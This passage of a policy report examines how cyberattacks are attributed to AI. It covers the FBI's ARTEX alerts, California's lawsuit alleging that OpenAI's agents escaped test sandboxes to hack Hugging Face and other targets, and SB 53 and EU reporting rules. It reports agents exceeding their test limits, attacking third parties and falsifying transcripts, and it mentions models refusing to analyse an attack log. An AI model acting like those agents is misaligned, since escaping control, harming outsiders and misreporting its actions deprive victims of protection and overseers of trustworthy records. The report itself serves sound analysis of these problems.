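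At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most about 107 reports in those 16 days. If AI caused the entire increase, it was behind at least 87% of the reports. If a break-in at one popular software supplier led hundreds of its customers to file separate reports, the share could be close to zero. A newly published flaw that ordinary scanners can exploit, or a change in what companies have to report, could also cause a jump. The regulator could narrow down the possible causes by counting the separate intrusions behind the 830 reports and identifying which flaws the attackers used. To attribute the increase to AI, it would then have to check a sample of those intrusions for the traces that AI agents leave and compare it with a sample from the spring.

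## Consequences of attributing too much or too little to AI

Over-attribution means crediting AI with more of an attack than it did, and under-attribution means crediting it with less. Either error usually harms someone other than the investigator who makes it, such as the hacked company's customers, people who build or use language models, governments, or other victims who don't yet know that anything happened. Some of these harms are documented, and others are still hypothetical.

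### When AI gets too much blame

An FBI alert set off a false alarm in November 2026, even though it made no false attribution. The alert, issued on Friday, November 13, concerned ARTEX, a testing framework that attackers had adopted. A string of outages had begun the day before. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reports that the outages hit Microsoft 365, stopped flights across the United States for hours and spread to major banks the following Monday. A post about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office drew more than five million views. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said it was too early to rule out "malignant activity" and called for Congress to be briefed.

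Faulty networking equipment had grounded the flights, and Microsoft blamed a technical problem. Nobody found evidence that ARTEX or any other AI had caused an outage. But hackers did break into the websites of at least 178 organisations that Monday through a flaw in a shared service, which probably made a connection easier to believe.

The attacks in the alert were real, but retellings exaggerated the details. Stanton writes that one attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, whereas the alert's text, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only *attempted* sign-ins. Citing the FBI can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) traces most of the case details to companies. For example, Microsoft supplied the statement that some intrusions reached privileged access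 in under three hours, so a reader who cites both Microsoft and the FBI for it is citing the same source twice.

On 5 December the FBI published a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the FBI uses the term for attack frameworks that, it said in a post on X, "run familiar techniques at machine speed". Anyone who reads only the title will imagine a more alarming threat than the one the FBI describes.

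A company that blames AI may also spend its money on the wrong defences. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have documented a case where a mistaken attribution led to misdirected spending and then a second break-in. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes it plausible. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". According to the NCSC, AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If the freight company's attacker came in through a server that nobody had updated, a new AI monitoring product would not fix that server.

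The NCSC thinks AI does make a difference, because an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the strongest models changes the risk for every organisation. The two posts are consistent, because an old weakness becomes more dangerous when attackers find it sooner. Both support spending more on updates and passwords, and doing it faster.

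Over-attribution can also excuse a company that neglected its systems, at the expense of the people whose data it lost. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has attributed the coming danger to vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's own announcement, attributes it to "tech on the cheap". There seems to be no court case in which a hacked company escaped liability by pointing to AI, so this harm, too, is argued rather than documented. AI could sometimes be a fair excuse. A company that installs updates every week is not obviously careless if an AI agent exploits a flaw two hours after the fix comes out. But the excuse is the short time the company had to install the fix, and it would apply equally if the attacker were a fast human.

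A mistaken attribution harms providers and their customers if it leads to restrictions on a model that contributed little to the incident. This could easily happen with ARTEX. YAC News reports that it contains no AI model of its own, and *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that it can use any large language model. If investigators found one model's name in an ARTEX settings file and a government restricted that model, attackers could switch to another the same day. Defenders might find it harder to switch, since hosted models have already refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack log. No restriction so far is known to have been based on a mistaken attribution.

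In relations between states, the danger is that people will mistake the origin of a tool for the origin of an attack. The Wall Street Journal identified ARTEX's developer as a Chinese engineer, Li Puhua, who denies any connection with the attacks. Criminals and state groups in any country can use the copies that remain online. Martin's November report on the NCSC says that ARTEX was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. A diplomat who took "Chinese AI tool" to mean "Chinese attack" could wrongly accuse China of a break-in by an unknown criminal. There is no sign that this has happened. Google avoided the risk with exploit_agent by not naming a state, as Otto notes.

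### When AI gets too little

A company that expects a human intruder may respond too slowly. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder before acting, to find every machine the intruder has reached. That can be sensible against a person who types commands by hand and has to sleep. But if the team watches for four hours, an attacker as fast as the fastest ones in the FBI's alert will have had privileged access for more than an hour. The speed is documented, but there is no published case in which investigators showed that a wrong guess about AI caused such a delay.

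Under-attribution also hides misuse from the company that could stop it. The RubyGems flood, which security companies blamed on criminals, may be the best example. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that California now alleges OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages, and that the library had to remove more than 500 of them. If so, asking OpenAI in May might have exposed the problem two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But it might have changed nothing, because OpenAI's staff already had their own warnings and let the tests continue.

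Lawmakers can't respond to incidents they haven't heard of. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that in July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and that no law required other developers to disclose escapes. California says OpenAI has since privately admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily break-ins at other companies. It is reasonable to guess that legislators would have acted sooner if they had known that number.

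The most direct harm is to victims who never hear about an attack. Australia's government learned in September of an intrusion in June, so it could not have warned anyone before then. Others may be in the same position. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have demanded more information, and California accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

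### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes reports that the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community at large. The state is asking the court to end the alleged nuisance, order OpenAI to restore or give up money, and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation of the competition law. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

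OpenAI has already published reports that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so California's lawsuit against the company is about who is to blame, not who carried out the attack. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's objection to "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Blaming rogue AI here is similar to the negligent victim's excuse, because even a correct attribution to AI can distract from the people who set it running.

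OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major lab had identified. This argument may help the company show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also helps California, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

Attribution will matter more for the other incidents. The complaint also covers the RubyGems packages and about 17,000 edits to the German wiki, and the state will have to connect each incident to OpenAI's agents unless the company concedes the connection. In a California civil case, the state would normally have to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

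It will also have to say what counts as one violation. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) leads with the allegation of more than 80 escapes. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the penalty would be $44 million. The law doesn't settle which unit a court would accept, but the answer could depend on whether records are detailed enough to separate one agent's acts from another's.

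### What triggers a report

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, and an analysis by the California State Assembly set out what counts:

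1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the files that make it work), changes them or takes them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

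An AI-run theft from the freight company would trigger none of these. Nobody was hurt, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

KQED writes that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The first claim is probably right. The second is less clear, because the exclusion belongs to the fourth trigger and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack. METR later found that some agents had falsified their transcripts, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

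Attribution can decide whether a larger attack counts as a catastrophic risk under the law, for two reasons. First, the definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that did $2 billion of damage might therefore count if an agent ran it alone, but not if a person approved each step, unless it met another part of the definition. The same distinction separates the third claim from the fourth. Second, the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If an agent starts a conventional scanner and the scanner finds the way in, someone has to decide how much the model contributed.

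Article 73 of the EU's AI Act contains a broader duty, but for different systems. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AI Investigations lists the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 after a death, and two for the most widespread incidents or those affecting critical infrastructure. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The Act gives no percentage for that phrase, but the standard is clearly lower than certainty, which suits a warning that authorities need quickly.

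"High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring or running a power grid. A programming agent doesn't become high-risk because a criminal hacks with it, so Article 73 would not cover most of the attacks in this report. Article 73 also isn't fully in force. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

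Article 55 fits better because it makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position*. But a provider can report only incidents it recognises. If the victim thinks a person broke in and the provider sees what looks like ordinary security testing, neither has a reason to tell anyone.

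### Operations that a state delegates to a machine

A state can't avoid responsibility for an attack by letting software carry it out. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which governments and courts widely treat as a guide to existing law. Under these rules, anything a state's organs, including its army, do counts as an act of the state. If an officer of Unit 61398 launched an AI agent against the freight company, the agent would be the officer's tool, and China would be as responsible as if the officer had typed every command.

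The agent might go further than the officer intended. Under the same articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Lawyers could extend this rule to an agent that attacks the wrong company, but the rule is about people and institutions, and no international court seems to have applied it to software. A simpler argument is that a state that releases an agent with vague instructions has chosen to accept the consequences.

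Private hackers are a harder case. A state is responsible for them if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. Suppose a ministry hires a contractor to rob one bank, and the contractor's AI agent chooses and robs 12 more by itself. The ministry's control over the other 12 thefts is doubtful. To settle this, investigators would need to know who wrote the target list, and the share of commands that came from a model would be almost no help.

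A state that suffers a wrongful act may take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but they are unlawful if it has blamed the wrong country. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, how the US would treat the Hugging Face intrusion if a foreign state had done it on purpose. Chaudhry expected the US to name a threat group and eventually bring an indictment or sanctions. The agents' behaviour looked like a spy's, so a government acting on the first week's evidence could have punished an uninvolved country.

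### Different decisions need different probabilities

These decisions require different levels of certainty. Cutting off a stolen account and accusing a government can rest on the same evidence, but wrongly accusing a government does much more harm.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. If the company acts and the claim is false, it pays for a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the company does nothing and the claim is true, it pays for a miss, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

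**p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)**

The table uses invented costs to apply this to the freight company, which estimated about a 70% chance, with a range of 30% to 90%, that an agent had issued the commands.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model provider to preserve its records | 1 | 19 | 5% | Act |
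| Contain the attack at once instead of watching the intruder | 1 | 9 | 10% | Act |
| Announce publicly that an AI agent did it | 4 | 1 | 80% | Wait |

The range matters as well as the best estimate. Even at 30%, the company should contain the attack, so it would gain nothing by investigating further first. But the threshold for the announcement lies inside the range, so more evidence could change that decision and is worth waiting for.

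Other organisations would have different thresholds. A hospital that has to disconnect its patient records to contain an incident might rate the harm of a false alarm at 6 instead of 1, which would raise its threshold for containment to 40%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts.

The calculation goes wrong when the person deciding doesn't bear the harm from a mistake. In the table, a false public accusation does 4 units of harm in total. If most of that falls on the model provider and only 0.25 units fall on the freight company, the company will want to make the accusation once it thinks there is a 20% chance that AI was involved. This may explain some confident announcements better than bad statistics do.

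The advice in the FBI's December warning follows a similar pattern, though without a formula, as Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI wants companies to revoke stolen credentials and isolate hacked systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. It wants a person to approve any payment that an AI tool starts after reading outside material such as an invoice. It also published 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, and tells companies to check each one before blocking it, because a cloud company may since have given the address to a harmless customer.

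The FBI's signs of an AI agent are fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials. These are enough to justify containment but would not be enough for an accusation, since a skilled human team can produce all three. The word "artex" in the label a program sends to a website is a more specific clue, but the FBI warns that attackers may change these labels, and anyone could add the word to mislead an investigator. An attacker who knows what triggers automatic containment can also set it off deliberately to make a company lock out its own staff.

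### Proposed remedies

AI Investigations calls for a shared standard of evidence, so that "an agent did this" would mean the same thing in reports by different companies. It also notes that there is no agreed way to preserve an agent's session for later examination. A standard for how to report a finding would be more practical than a checklist of signs. Attackers would read a checklist and remove the signs, and it would be out of date within months. Companies could agree to name the claim, list the rival explanations and publish a probability without telling attackers anything useful. But nobody would have to follow such a standard, and a vendor with a dramatic story has a reason not to.

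Cooperation between providers and victims would probably help most, because each has evidence the other lacks. The freight company could send a provider the exact text and time of its strange query and ask for a yes or no on whether the provider's records match. The provider would have to guard against attackers who pose as victims to learn whether anyone has noticed them, and protect customers whose innocent work matches. It could reduce both risks by preserving the records at once and releasing them only after checking who is asking, or on a court's order. A conflict of interest is harder to deal with, since a provider may be the culprit, as OpenAI was, or may fear a lawsuit like California's. The NCSC also links the recent rise in attacks partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access, so many victims would have nobody to ask or would ask the wrong company.

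An independent body could examine the evidence when the provider has a stake in the result. Bieringer and colleagues propose a related organisation for attacks *on* AI systems, which would review and label incidents much as others assign CVE numbers, and they expect the work to need considerable resources. Attribution would need even more, because it depends on private logs, whereas a catalogue can record a flaw from a public description. Without legal powers, an attribution body would see only what companies chose to show it. In 2017, RAND researchers proposed an international consortium to name the groups and states behind cyberattacks, but governments' reluctance to share secret intelligence is an obvious obstacle. A body that ruled only on what AI did would be easier to set up, because it wouldn't have to accuse a state. It would still be too slow to help with containment. It would be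 most useful in large disputed cases such as GTG-1002, where a few outsiders with access to the prompts could have answered most of the critics.

The easiest proposal to carry out is to add a question about AI to the forms that companies already fill in after a break-in. SB 53 comes close to requiring this. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer's report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to report what the model did or how anyone knows.

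A badly designed question could make the problem worse. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI-generated database entry on GTG-1002, shows the problems that can arise when a system fills in such a field from press reports. One note says that the hackers successfully infiltrated about 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Another mentions that some experts were sceptical but still classifies the event as an AI incident. The entry also lists an article about Claude's political bias as related.

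A yes-or-no box would invite the same errors, and it would push a company that hadn't looked for AI into answering "no". A better form would have a separate question for each of the four claims, with the options "yes", "no", "cannot tell" and "did not examine". Companies would also state the basis for each answer, such as a provider's record, a session log or the style of a script. Companies in the middle of an emergency would often choose "did not examine". The number of those answers would be worth having despite the considerable paperwork, because without it nobody can tell how many attacks the published figures leave out.
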